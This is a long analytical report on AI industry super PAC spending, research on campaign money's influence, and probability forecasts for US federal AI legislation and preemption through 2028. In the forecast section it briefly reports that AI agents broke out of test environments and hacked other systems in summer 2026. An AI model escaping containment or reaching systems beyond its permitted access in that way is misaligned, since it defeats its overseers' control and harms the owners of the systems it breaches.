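The donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. That difference rests on small numbers, about 8 meetings with senior people in 64 offices for donors, against 3 in 127 for the comparison group. Still, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The email didn't say that anyone had given to the member, so offices were responding to people who might give to her later, or to her opponent. This is close to the threat model.

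The study can't show whether meetings changed any member's position on the bill, because only nine members cosponsored it during the study, the same share of each group.

### What firms get back

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested whether a company's share price rises when a candidate it donated to wins. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, the study covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. They compared firms whose candidate barely won with firms whose candidate barely lost. If winners changed policy to help their donors, the first group's shares should have risen relative to the second's, but they did not. A second method, which used betting odds to track changes in Senate races during the campaign, gave nearly identical results.

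The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a firm's value for each additional official. For a company worth $100 billion, that limit is $300 million, while corporate PACs can give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election. A contribution could therefore pay for itself many times over without the study detecting it.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found much larger effects with a similar method. In close special elections for Congress, firms that had supported the winner gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their equity value relative to firms that had supported the loser. The two findings can't both hold for elections in general. The other study deserves more weight because it is larger. Special elections are few, so a handful of unusual ones could drive Akey's result. The larger study's result also held across many subsets of its data, including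 before and after *Citizens United*.

Neither study tests the threat model very well. If an industry frightens both candidates into supporting it, its shares shouldn't move when one of them beats the other, so the null result is consistent with the model. The effect of a law that helps every crypto or AI company equally would also be hard to detect by comparing firms that backed the winner with firms that backed the loser.

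### The states that lost their bans

*Citizens United* created a natural experiment. Before 2010, nearly half the states banned independent spending by corporations, and most of those also banned it by unions. The ruling struck down all these bans at once and left the law in the other states unchanged, so researchers can compare what happened in the two groups afterwards.

*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the Citizens United ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. An earlier version of the paper covered more than 38,000 legislative races, according to Facing South's *Republicans make big advances thanks to Citizens United* (2014). *After citizens united* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) also found more Republican wins and more conservative legislatures.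 Craig (2017) puts its estimate at three to four extra points of vote share. The effect depended on which groups could use the ruling to spend more. The Monkey Cage (2017), a political science blog, reports that the Republican share of seats rose by as much as 12 points where unions were weak and corporations strong, but barely changed where unions were strong.

Three or four points of vote share is far more than one would expect from estimates of the effect of television advertising, even allowing for how little voters know about state legislators. Part of the gain may come from white working-class voters, who were moving towards Republicans in the same years in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all states that lost bans. Comparing each state with its own past removes old differences between states, but not a new trend that coincided with the ruling.

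Researchers disagree more about whether the money changed policy. Abdul-Razzak and colleagues found no effect on the funds that states pass to local governments. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) noted that corporations have no common interest in those funds, and studied laws that matter to business directly. They compared each of the 23 affected states with a weighted mix of unaffected states that had followed the same path before 2010. After the ruling, top corporate tax rates in the affected states were about 4 percent lower than in the comparison, equivalent to a rate of about 6.7 percent instead of 7. In the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, the gap was about 8 percent. Rules on lawsuits also shifted in favour of corporate defendants, while laws on abortion, guns and the seizure of private land did not change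 significantly.

A general move to the right doesn't easily explain that pattern, because it should have changed abortion and gun laws too. Gilens and colleagues think the threat of more spending may be part of the reason. Independent spending by companies and unions was only about a fifth of what candidates raised, but officials knew that companies could spend more if a bill hurt them. The study can't separate this effect from the simpler possibility that the money elected more business-friendly legislators.

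Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022) found in *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital* that the states that lost bans had more political turnover and, to their surprise, higher labour income, which they attribute to stronger political competition. This is consistent with Gilens and colleagues' findings, because lower corporate taxes and higher pay can occur together, but it contradicts the assumption that corporate gains from political spending must come at workers' expense.

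### The AI networks' first attempts

So far there is much less evidence that lawmakers have given way to Leading the Future than to Fairshake.

CNBC reports that Governor Kathy Hochul successfully pressed New York legislators to cut back the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, and those changes won over Leading the Future. The timing is consistent with Hochul responding to the threat of election spending, since the super PAC network had launched a few months before she signed the law in December 2025 and she faced re-election the next year. But the changes also brought the law closer to California's, and companies were lobbying her directly. If she wanted to avoid a conflict between two big states' rules, she might have sought the same changes without the super PAC network.

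The network's $8 million campaign against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the tougher version, couldn't change a law that was already settled. It makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, and those who follow the news casually may remember only that he lost.

Congress's failed attempts to override state AI laws offer little evidence that the threat of election spending sways lawmakers. The Senate voted 99–1 against the first in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched. Another failed that December, when the group already had a large budget and had said it would spend it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". That leaves room for a bill that replaces state laws with federal rules, which Public First might also accept. If such a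 bill passes, it will be hard to tell how much fear of either network contributed to the compromise.

Some of the most visible changes of position, such as Greg Abbott's and Josh Shapiro's on data centres, went against the industry, probably because voters had moved that way. Candidates can't refuse a super PAC's help, because the group doesn't need their permission, but they can campaign against the group, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah. They can also court its support simply by endorsing a "national framework" for AI.

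Unlike Fairshake, each AI network also faces a rival with comparable money. A lawmaker who votes for strict AI rules may attract ads from Leading the Future but can hope that Public First will answer them, while one who votes to block state laws has to worry about ads from Public First. If the two threats are about equal, they roughly cancel out. They won't be equal everywhere, though. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

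## A forecast of AI regulation politics through 2028

As of December 2026, no federal law sets safety rules for frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable AI systems) or stops states from writing their own. Congress could pass either kind of law by the end of 2028, but Donald Trump will be president until January 2029, so almost any new federal law before then will need his signature.

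### Where the law stands

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, writes that the White House then tried to pass the same ban in a defence bill. When that failed, it issued an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

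The order, signed in December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depends largely on lawsuits. By May, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) was describing the strategy as incomplete.

The Justice Department has succeeded once in challenging a state AI law. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that the department joined the case two weeks later, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked the law, and state lawmakers moved to replace it with a narrower one. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is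 weak evidence of how the department would do against a state that fought back.

Other states have gone the opposite way. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, has been in force since January. Illinois has the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Trahan. Governor Kathy Hochul, who pressed legislators to weaken New York's RAISE Act in 2025, now wants to build on it. Colvin (2026) reports in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies in September to speed up a law on independent oversight and "kill switches".

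Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most relevant ones have sponsors from both parties or come from a Republican:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years; require audits of four leading developers twice a year | Draft published in June |
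| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Set safety and transparency requirements for frontier developers | Introduced in the summer; Trahan is writing a tougher version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers able to shut their systems down; let three federal officials step in | Not passed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (R), Josh Gottheimer (D) | Set national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents | Not passed |
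| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Require a way for humans to shut a system down in an emergency | Blocked in the Senate in September |

The details of the June draft come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and those of the last three bills from Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

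They will start in a very different Congress. On November 17, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported that Democrats led Republicans 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. The law firm expects AI to top the agenda in January and Democrats to use subpoenas to examine the administration and the companies.

Trump has given them little encouragement. He called the industry's warnings about AI a "HOAX" in September and described himself as the only guardrail AI needs. Giella recalls that Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

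Republicans control Congress for a few more weeks. They have to pass a government funding bill by December 11 and want to finish the annual defence bill, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026). Either bill could carry a last attempt at preemption. Preemption has already lost a 99–1 vote and been left out of last year's defence bill, so the chance of this attempt becoming law is probably around 2 percent.

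### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2025 and 2026, journalists and lawyers made many predictions about AI industry election spending and preemption. Almost all were in words rather than numerical probabilities, so scoring them requires some interpretation.

All three predictions about Congress were right. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal AI standard "long odds" of passing that year, even though Trump had published a roadmap in March for one that would override state laws. The newsletter Transformer doubted that the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would get far in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that neither Congress nor Trump was likely to act before the midterms. However, someone who knew nothing about the subject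 could have done equally well by always predicting that Congress wouldn't pass an AI bill.

Predictions about who was winning did worse. In July 2025, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that AI safety advocates kept losing every big policy fight, just after two Republican senators agreed on a version of the ban on state laws. Transformer acknowledged in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that the deal collapsed in less than 24 hours, ending the ban. Leading the Future launched a month later, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) recall in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it looked set to "bulldoze through the midterms". It won nearly all its primaries but lost the only competitive general election on which it spent heavily.

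Hashim and Irwin made the opposite mistake in October 2026, when they bet that the network would make no big moves before the vote. They put its spending at $28.4 million. By November 11, PaidForPolitics counted $36.0 million. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the network had clearly kept spending.

In April, Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted that Republicans would step up their preemption campaign before November. They kept trying, but the terms changed. The summer's main proposal paired a temporary freeze on state laws with mandatory audits, and by October Hashim and Irwin considered preemption without an equivalent federal standard "untenable".

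Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicted in May that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties by 2028. This came true early. By November, Democrats across the country were campaigning against data centres, and Republicans such as Doug Fiefia in Utah were campaigning against the industry's money.

### The forecasts

The probabilities in this table are the author's judgement. Each is given as a range because small changes in the assumptions shift it by several percentage points.

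| Question | Date | Base rate | Author's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a federal law put binding safety duties on frontier developers? | December 31, 2028 | About 25% per Congress | 25–45% |
| Will Congress override any kind of state law aimed at AI developers? | December 31, 2028 | 9–20% per Congress | 20–35% |
| Will it do so without comparable federal duties? | December 31, 2028 | Two failures in 2025 | 1–4% |
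| Will AI super PACs spend more than $79 million on federal races? | November 2028 election | Crypto groups spent more in their second big cycle | 75–90% |
| Will voters be unable to trace a larger share of the money before they vote? | November 2028 election | About 39% in 2025–26 | 60–75% |
| Will at least half the main Democratic presidential candidates refuse AI industry money? | First contest of 2028 | Similar pledges were common in 2020 | 45–65% |
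| Will at least half the main Republican ones? | First contest of 2028 | No similar pledge | 2–7% |

### A federal law on frontier developers, step by step

The question is whether a statute in force by the end of 2028 will require frontier developers to take safety measures, such as testing models, admitting auditors or reporting incidents, with penalties for those that don't.

Congress has passed no such law in the two Congresses since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For events that have not happened yet, a crude estimate known as Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

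chance next time = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) = (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

That is only a starting point, because the next Congress differs so much from the last two. Working through the steps gives a better estimate. The table gives the chance of each step if the steps before it succeed.

| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve a bill with binding duties | 90% | 90% |
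| The House passes it | 85% | 77% |
| The Senate passes it with at least 60 votes | 70% | 54% |
| Both chambers agree on one text | 85% | 46% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 50% | 23% |

Democrats will chair every committee and have repeatedly called AI a priority, so the first step is the easiest. Their House majority is also comfortable, but a popular bill can still die there. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy law 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor, largely because California's Democrats didn't want it to override their state's stronger law. House Democrats raised the same objection to the June AI draft, rejecting its three-year freeze within hours.

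In the Senate, 55 Democrats would need five Republican votes. Hashim expects those to be easier to win than ever, because the scale of the defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump. Some Republican senators, including Kennedy, do want rules. But senators blocked Kennedy's own bill in September, and the CLARITY Act on crypto failed that month with 49 votes after both parties had spent a year negotiating it, so 70 percent may be too high.

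Trump's signature is the hardest step to judge. He calls the warnings a hoax and would probably veto a strict bill today, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. But the White House would probably have helped write any bill that had already won over several Republican senators, so Trump is more likely to sign such a bill than his speeches suggest.

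Trump also needs Congress to pass the law he asked for in his March roadmap, which would override state rules, and Democrats can demand binding duties in exchange. For the same reason, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto threat as an opening for a light-touch law. Trump has signed technology rules before, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, posted without the subject's consent.

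The industry's position has also changed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all called for more government oversight after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems in the summer. In October a government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked for an incident reporting system, so the administration is doing some regulatory work even though its leader denies that regulation is needed.

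Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted yes, an override would still need about 12 Republican senators and more than 30 House Republicans. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the defence bill for 2021, which he had rejected partly because it left internet companies' protection from lawsuits in place. AI rules that can't pass alone would most likely be attached to a defence bill too.

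The table covers a standalone bill. If that fails, sponsors can attach a smaller set of duties to the defence bills of 2027 and 2028 or to a spending deal. A 15 percent chance for that route raises the total:

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.15 = 0.34, or about 34%

The result depends most on whether Trump would sign. If his chance of signing were 30 percent, the total would be about 27 percent, and if it were 70 percent, the total would be about 42 percent. Raising the chance of House passage from 85 to 100 percent would raise the product in the table by only four points.

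Hashim is more optimistic and expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Congress seldom moves that fast. Even the GENIUS Act on stablecoins, which Trump enthusiastically supported, didn't become law until July of the new Congress's first year. The chance that a binding law is in force by the end of June 2027 is about 5–10 percent.

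Sceptics can point to the midterms, where only about 1 percent of voters named AI as their top issue, so few lawmakers would lose their seats by letting a bill die. Trahan writes that exit polls showed AI and data centres to be major factors in how people voted, but voters will call many issues major if a pollster asks about each one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails. Support that high usually means the question is easy to agree with. It makes it politically safe for lawmakers to act but gives them little reason to hurry. The best reasons to think they will act anyway are that Democrats believe they have a mandate and that more incidents like this summer's are likely in the next two years.

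### Will Congress override state AI laws?

Business groups have often asked Congress to replace a patchwork of state laws with one national law, and they usually wait a long time. Four well-known cases give a rough base rate:

| Subject | State laws began | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 1997 | Overrode most state laws in 2003 |
| Notice of data breaches | 2002 | Has passed no general law |
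| Labels on genetically modified food | 2013 | Overrode state laws in 2016 |
| Consumer privacy | 2018 | Has passed no comprehensive law |

Counting each two-year Congress in which states had acted and the industry wanted an override as one chance, there were about 22 chances across the four cases and two successes, or 9 percent. Without data breaches, which account for 12 of the chances, the rate is 20 percent. Four cases chosen from memory are a small sample, but both successes came when companies faced an immediate cost. Congress acted on spam two weeks before a strict California law was due to take effect, and on food labels four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

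AI companies are under less pressure of that kind. California's law has been in force for nearly a year, and as Trahan points out, many of the world's top AI companies are still there. Illinois' audits and any stricter laws that New York or Massachusetts passes in 2027 could change that.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, it is now most likely to do so as part of a federal standard. A binding federal law would probably include some preemption, since Republicans and the White House will insist on it, but Democrats could limit it to state rules that the federal law duplicates. A 34 percent chance that a binding law passes, multiplied by a 65 percent chance that it includes preemption, adds about 22 percentage points to the probability of an override. A last-minute rider this December and narrower bills that replace state laws, for example on children's use of chatbots, add another five.

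Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, which is what the industry sought in 2025. The Republican Congress was unable to pass such an override, and a Democratic Congress would have no reason to.

The Justice Department can still weaken state laws in court. A ruling that SB 53 or the RAISE Act is unconstitutional would achieve much of what preemption was meant to do and would not require a vote in Congress.

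### Will AI groups spend more?

The AI super PACs spent $79 million on federal races in 2025–26. The nearest precedent is crypto, whose super PACs spent about $130 million in 2024 and $170 million on the 2026 midterms, even though presidential years usually attract more money.

The total would be easy to beat. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. If it spends that and Public First matches its previous $27 million, the AI groups would need about $32 million more to reach the total, which is less than Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave in this cycle. There is almost no limit to how much can be spent on a presidential race, and Transformer has already published an article headlined *The AI money machine is gearing up for a huge 2028 election* in its series on 2028.

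The safety side has also gained new donors. According to Hashim and Irwin, a new super PAC called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in October, and Public First gave another $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53.

The main reason for doubt is Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-founder Greg Brockman had withdrawn $25 million, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028, but those donors may prefer to give directly to a presidential candidate's super PAC. Such donations would not be included in a count of spending by AI groups, so that count could fall while the industry's total political spending rises. The 10–25 percent chance of a decline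 mostly reflects this possibility.

### Will the money become harder to see?

A large share of the money was already untraceable. Public First's nonprofit passed $24.3 million to its super PACs without naming most of the original donors, an amount equal to 39 percent of the $62.8 million that the two networks spent on candidates. It is unclear whether the untraceable share will be higher in the next cycle.

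Donors have good reasons to hide where campaign money comes from. Disclosure embarrassed Brockman, and AIPAC moved some of its money to groups with unfamiliar names after its own name became a liability. Building the Future, a super PAC affiliated with Leading the Future that favours data centres, reported no donations up to September 30 and then spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina. Its money must have arrived after the reporting deadline, so voters there could not look up who had provided it.

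But secrecy makes it harder for a group to frighten lawmakers, who have to know who is threatening them. Fairshake announced its targets for that reason. A lobbyist can deliver the same message in private, though, so a group can make itself known to Congress without revealing itself to voters. Donors on the safety side have less reason to hide, because the public mostly agrees with them. If tech employees supply more of that money through committees that disclose their donors, the untraceable share could fall.

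Congress could also require dark-money groups to name their donors. Democrats have proposed bills to do this in one Congress after another since 2010, and Senate Republicans have blocked them. Such a bill has perhaps a 3 percent chance of becoming law before the 2028 election.

### Will candidates refuse AI money?

Candidates can't stop a super PAC from spending on their race, so a refusal here means a public promise not to take contributions from the industry's executives and company PACs, whether or not the candidate also asks the industry's super PACs to stay out.

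In the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, most candidates signed a pledge to refuse fossil fuel money, and nearly all refused corporate PAC money. They gave up little money by making these promises, because company PACs provide only a small part of a presidential campaign's funds. The promises were also loose. Joe Biden signed the fossil fuel pledge and then attended a fundraiser co-hosted by a founder of a natural gas company.

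The conditions for a similar pledge on AI are nearly in place. Possible Democratic contenders are already competing over who takes AI risk more seriously, according to Colvin and *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds clear divisions among the front-runners. Senator Jon Ossoff has called for inspectors in AI labs and an international treaty. Once one leading candidate signs a pledge, the rest will be asked at every debate whether they will sign too.

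A pledge to refuse AI industry money would have to define the industry. If it covered Anthropic's executives as well as OpenAI's, candidates would have to refuse money from people who want the same laws as they do, but if it covered only opponents of regulation, it would look like a favour to Anthropic. Some candidates will also rely on donors in California, where technology wealth supports much of the party. A pledge against "Big Tech" or data centre money is therefore more likely than one naming AI companies, and it would count in this forecast only if it plainly covered those companies.

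Few Republicans are likely to join. The party's presidential candidates have not usually refused an industry's money, and Trump still sets the party's position on AI. Some Republicans will probably follow Fiefia's example in state races, where they give up little by making the promise.

### Paths to 2028

The most likely outcome, at about 40 percent, is that the rival groups' threats offset each other in Congress and neither side wins enough votes to pass its preferred law.

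A stalemate would suit Public First because existing state laws would survive and states could pass new ones. Law360's *State AG Race Wins Set To Give Dems Control Of Most Offices* reports that Democrats are taking five more state attorney general offices, which will give them a majority nationwide, and WilmerHale expects a sharp rise in state legislation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard could be added.

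The more states legislate, the more a single national rule is worth to the companies. There is about a 25 percent chance that this leads to a compromise that both networks pay to promote. The networks already overlap, since Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Public First accepts preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard. A deal might combine independent audits, incident reports and shutdown requirements with a three-year preemption of state laws on the same subjects. If Trump signed it in late 2027, the preemption would end in late 2030 under a president not yet elected, so each side could hope for better terms later.

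The dispute would then be over how much power to give the government. Trahan wants it to be able to order a developer to fix or pause a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and wants independent evaluators inside the largest labs. Altman has accepted the evaluators, but nobody on the industry's side has publicly offered to let officials pause a model on those terms. Safety groups may also refuse a deal they consider too weak. One did so in June, complaining that a bipartisan draft did too little about dangerous systems, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

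A split along party lines is about as likely as a compromise. Leading the Future's remaining donors would back Republicans, safety donors would back Democrats, and voters would follow their party on AI as they do on other issues. Republicans who now sponsor safety bills would find it harder to vote for them in an election year. Congress would pass no AI law, and the presidential race would decide the direction of AI regulation in 2029. The Republican losses of 2026 make this path less attractive to industry donors, who would be relying on a single party that might lose again in 2028.

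The remaining 10 percent or so is the chance of a law passed over the industry's objections, most likely after an AI system caused serious and obvious harm. Lawmakers would face more public pressure than any super PAC could match, and the bill might go well beyond the 2026 proposals, imposing strict liability on developers or halting the most advanced training. Senator Bernie Sanders has already called for a pause on advanced AI, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, campaigned on a ban on superintelligence. Trump might still refuse to sign, but a disaster during his presidency is the event most likely to change his mind.

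## Signals that should change the forecast

New filings, polls and votes over the next two years should move these forecasts up or down. Bayes' rule gives the size of each move:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the forecast is true / chance of the signal if it is false)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30 percent forecast has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If a signal is twice as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, seeing the signal doubles the odds to 0.86, and the probability becomes 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46 percent.

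The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose a signal would appear 60 percent of the time if the forecast were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.7, which lowers a 30 percent forecast to about 20 percent.

The likelihood ratio is close to 1 for many events that make headlines. Leading the Future will probably announce a large fundraising total in 2027 whether or not its donors are losing interest, so the announcement should barely change the forecast. Two signals with the same cause should also count only once. For example, a single $12.5 million gift from Marc Andreessen would both lengthen the list of returning donors and raise the network's cash.

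### Where the numbers come from

The FEC's next year-end reports are due on Sunday, January 31, 2027, and some will arrive early. Leading the Future (2026) filed its last year-end report on January 30. The new reports will cover only the five weeks or so after November 23, so a blank one means little. The mid-year reports, due on July 31, cover six months. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer's database checks for new filings every six hours. The FEC's own summaries take longer. Its *PAC Table 3a* (2026), which lists every super PAC's receipts and closing cash for 2025, is dated March 17.

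Polls and ad counts have no fixed dates. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) polls likely voters in competitive districts on which issue should be Congress's top priority, and Navigator has repeated it every three to five months. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) searched the transcripts of television ads in House and Senate races. The same method could measure what share of the AI networks' ads mention AI, a figure nobody seems to have published.

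The numbers in brackets in the table are the author's estimates of how many times likelier each signal is if the forecast is true.

| What to measure | Where and when | Value to compare with | Level that would matter | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Leading the Future from Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | FEC filings, January 31 and July 31, 2027 | $12.5 million each in August 2025 and again in February 2026 | $25 million from the pair by June 30, 2027 | AI groups spend over $79 million in 2028 (×3) |
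| Leading the Future's cash on hand | The same filings | $31.5 million in its main committee at mid-2026 | Below $15 million at mid-2027 | They spend less than that (×2) |
| Republican share of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates | FEC spending reports, through the spring 2028 primaries | 64% | 85% | AI policy splits along party lines (×2) |
| Share of the two networks' money in contested general elections | FEC reports and independent race ratings, late October 2028 | 5% | 25% | Donors no longer fear that their support hurts candidates |
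| Share of the networks' ads that mention AI | Ad transcripts and online ad libraries, 2027–28 | No published share; many ads left it out | 25% | The networks' own tests show that AI wins them votes |
| Voters who have heard of Leading the Future | POLITICO Poll, no fixed date | 9% in April | About half, in a district where it spends heavily | Its support may start to cost candidates votes |
| Voters who name AI as Congress's top priority | Navigator Research, every few months | 1% in May | 3% | Congress passes a binding safety law (×1.5) |
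| Senate votes on preemption | Senate website, same day, from January 2027 | 99–1 against a ban on state laws, July 2025 | 55 votes to take up a bill that pairs preemption with federal duties | Congress passes a binding law and overrides some state laws (×2) |
| Pledges to refuse AI industry money | Campaign websites and debates, 2027 | No common pledge | One of the three leading Democrats signs | At least half the main Democrats refuse it (×3) |
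| AI money in special elections and 2027 state races | FEC and state agencies, up to the vote on November 2, 2027 | Meta's committees in Texas and California; no national total | $5 million in Virginia and New Jersey together | Stalemate in Congress while states legislate (×1.5) |

### Reading the money

Someone who gives an 80 percent chance that AI groups will spend more than they did in 2026 should move to about 92 percent if Andreessen and Horowitz give another $25 million by the end of June. If they give nothing by then, the forecast should fall only a little, because their first gifts of the last cycle came in August of the off year. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an unnamed Democratic fundraiser in Silicon Valley who said the network was "trying to hide right now". That could be accurate or gossip, and the July filing will be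 much better evidence.

Cash on hand is a useful signal of future spending for Leading the Future but not for Public First, whose nonprofit refilled its super PACs' accounts as they emptied and doesn't have to publish its balance. Axios reported that the network's three super PACs held about $2.1 million in total at the end of June 2026. They had spent $16.6 million by about June 22, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and their spending reached $26.8 million by November.

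Leading the Future's late money also went through Building the Future, a committee whose balance had been zero. The December 1 figures in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* show that the committee spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, up from $400,000 in earlier counts. The reports due on December 3 and January 31 should show who paid.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. The Republican share, 64 percent, is a rough measure of how partisan the network is. That share would have been 56 percent without the $5.2 million spent supporting Graham. The share would be unlikely to reach 85 percent if the network still sought allies in both parties, even in a cycle with one expensive Republican race.

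More money for contested general elections would show that donors' private polling no longer worried them. That signal would come very late, because the comparable count for 2028 won't exist until the last days of the campaign. Special elections will give earlier hints. The most useful would be one where, unlike in the New York primary, one AI network spends heavily and its rival stays out.

Both houses of the Virginia and New Jersey legislatures are up for election in November 2027. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, doesn't limit what people or companies can give to state candidates, so a count of AI money there has to include direct donations as well as super PAC ads.

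### Reading polls and votes

AI's rank among voters' issues depends so much on the question that only answers to the same question are worth comparing over time. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But people could name several issues, and 85 percent included the economy. Gallup found the same month that 30 percent called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Anyone who compared either figure with Navigator's 1 percent from May would mistake a difference between questions for a surge.

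The 3 percent threshold comes from the earlier arithmetic for issue voters. At that level, the margin shifts by 1.8 points, about as much as a 1,000-airing lead would shift it in a House race. In a survey of 1,500 people, a rise from 1 to 3 percent would be too large for sampling error to explain.

Lawmakers act on what they believe about voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. If the share naming AI or data centres rose to 20 percent, members would start to see a vote on AI as risky, even if voters' views had hardly changed.

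The threshold for name recognition comes from the earlier example of a House candidate with 150,000 supporters. She would lose more votes because of the donor than she gained from the ads only if a little over half of her supporters noticed who had paid for the ads and a similar share of those knew the group. If name recognition rose from 9 to 20 percent, she would still gain far more votes than she lost.

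Among recorded votes, the first vote on a combined bill will be the most informative. A vote on preemption alone would probably fail again, and another lopsided defeat would barely change the forecast because it is widely expected. But if 20 senators supported preemption alone, the 1–4 percent chance of an override without federal duties would be too low.

Before a major floor vote, the White House often publishes its position in a Statement of Administration Policy. The forecast of a binding law depends most on Trump's signature, so a statement supporting such a bill should at least double the odds, raising the forecast from 34 percent to about 51 percent or higher.

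### Numbers that mislead

Groups will advertise their win rates after every election, but a group can raise its rate just by choosing safe seats. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts goals achieved instead, typically when a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses. By that rule, Alex Bores's defeat was a success for Leading the Future, even though the winner had co-sponsored the law the group disliked.

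Independent expenditures are a better measure than totals raised, because a group reports them only once it has committed the money to a particular race. Totals raised include money that will never pay for ads. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future claimed to have started 2026 with $70 million in cash, while its main committee's filing showed that the committee had raised only $50.3 million in total. In July the two big networks' own totals came to more than $200 million, according to CNBC, but they went on to spend only $62.8 million on federal candidates. The difference included the $20 million that Anthropic had given by then, which Public First Action can't use in elections, and some of the rest may have been pledges or money held by nonprofits.

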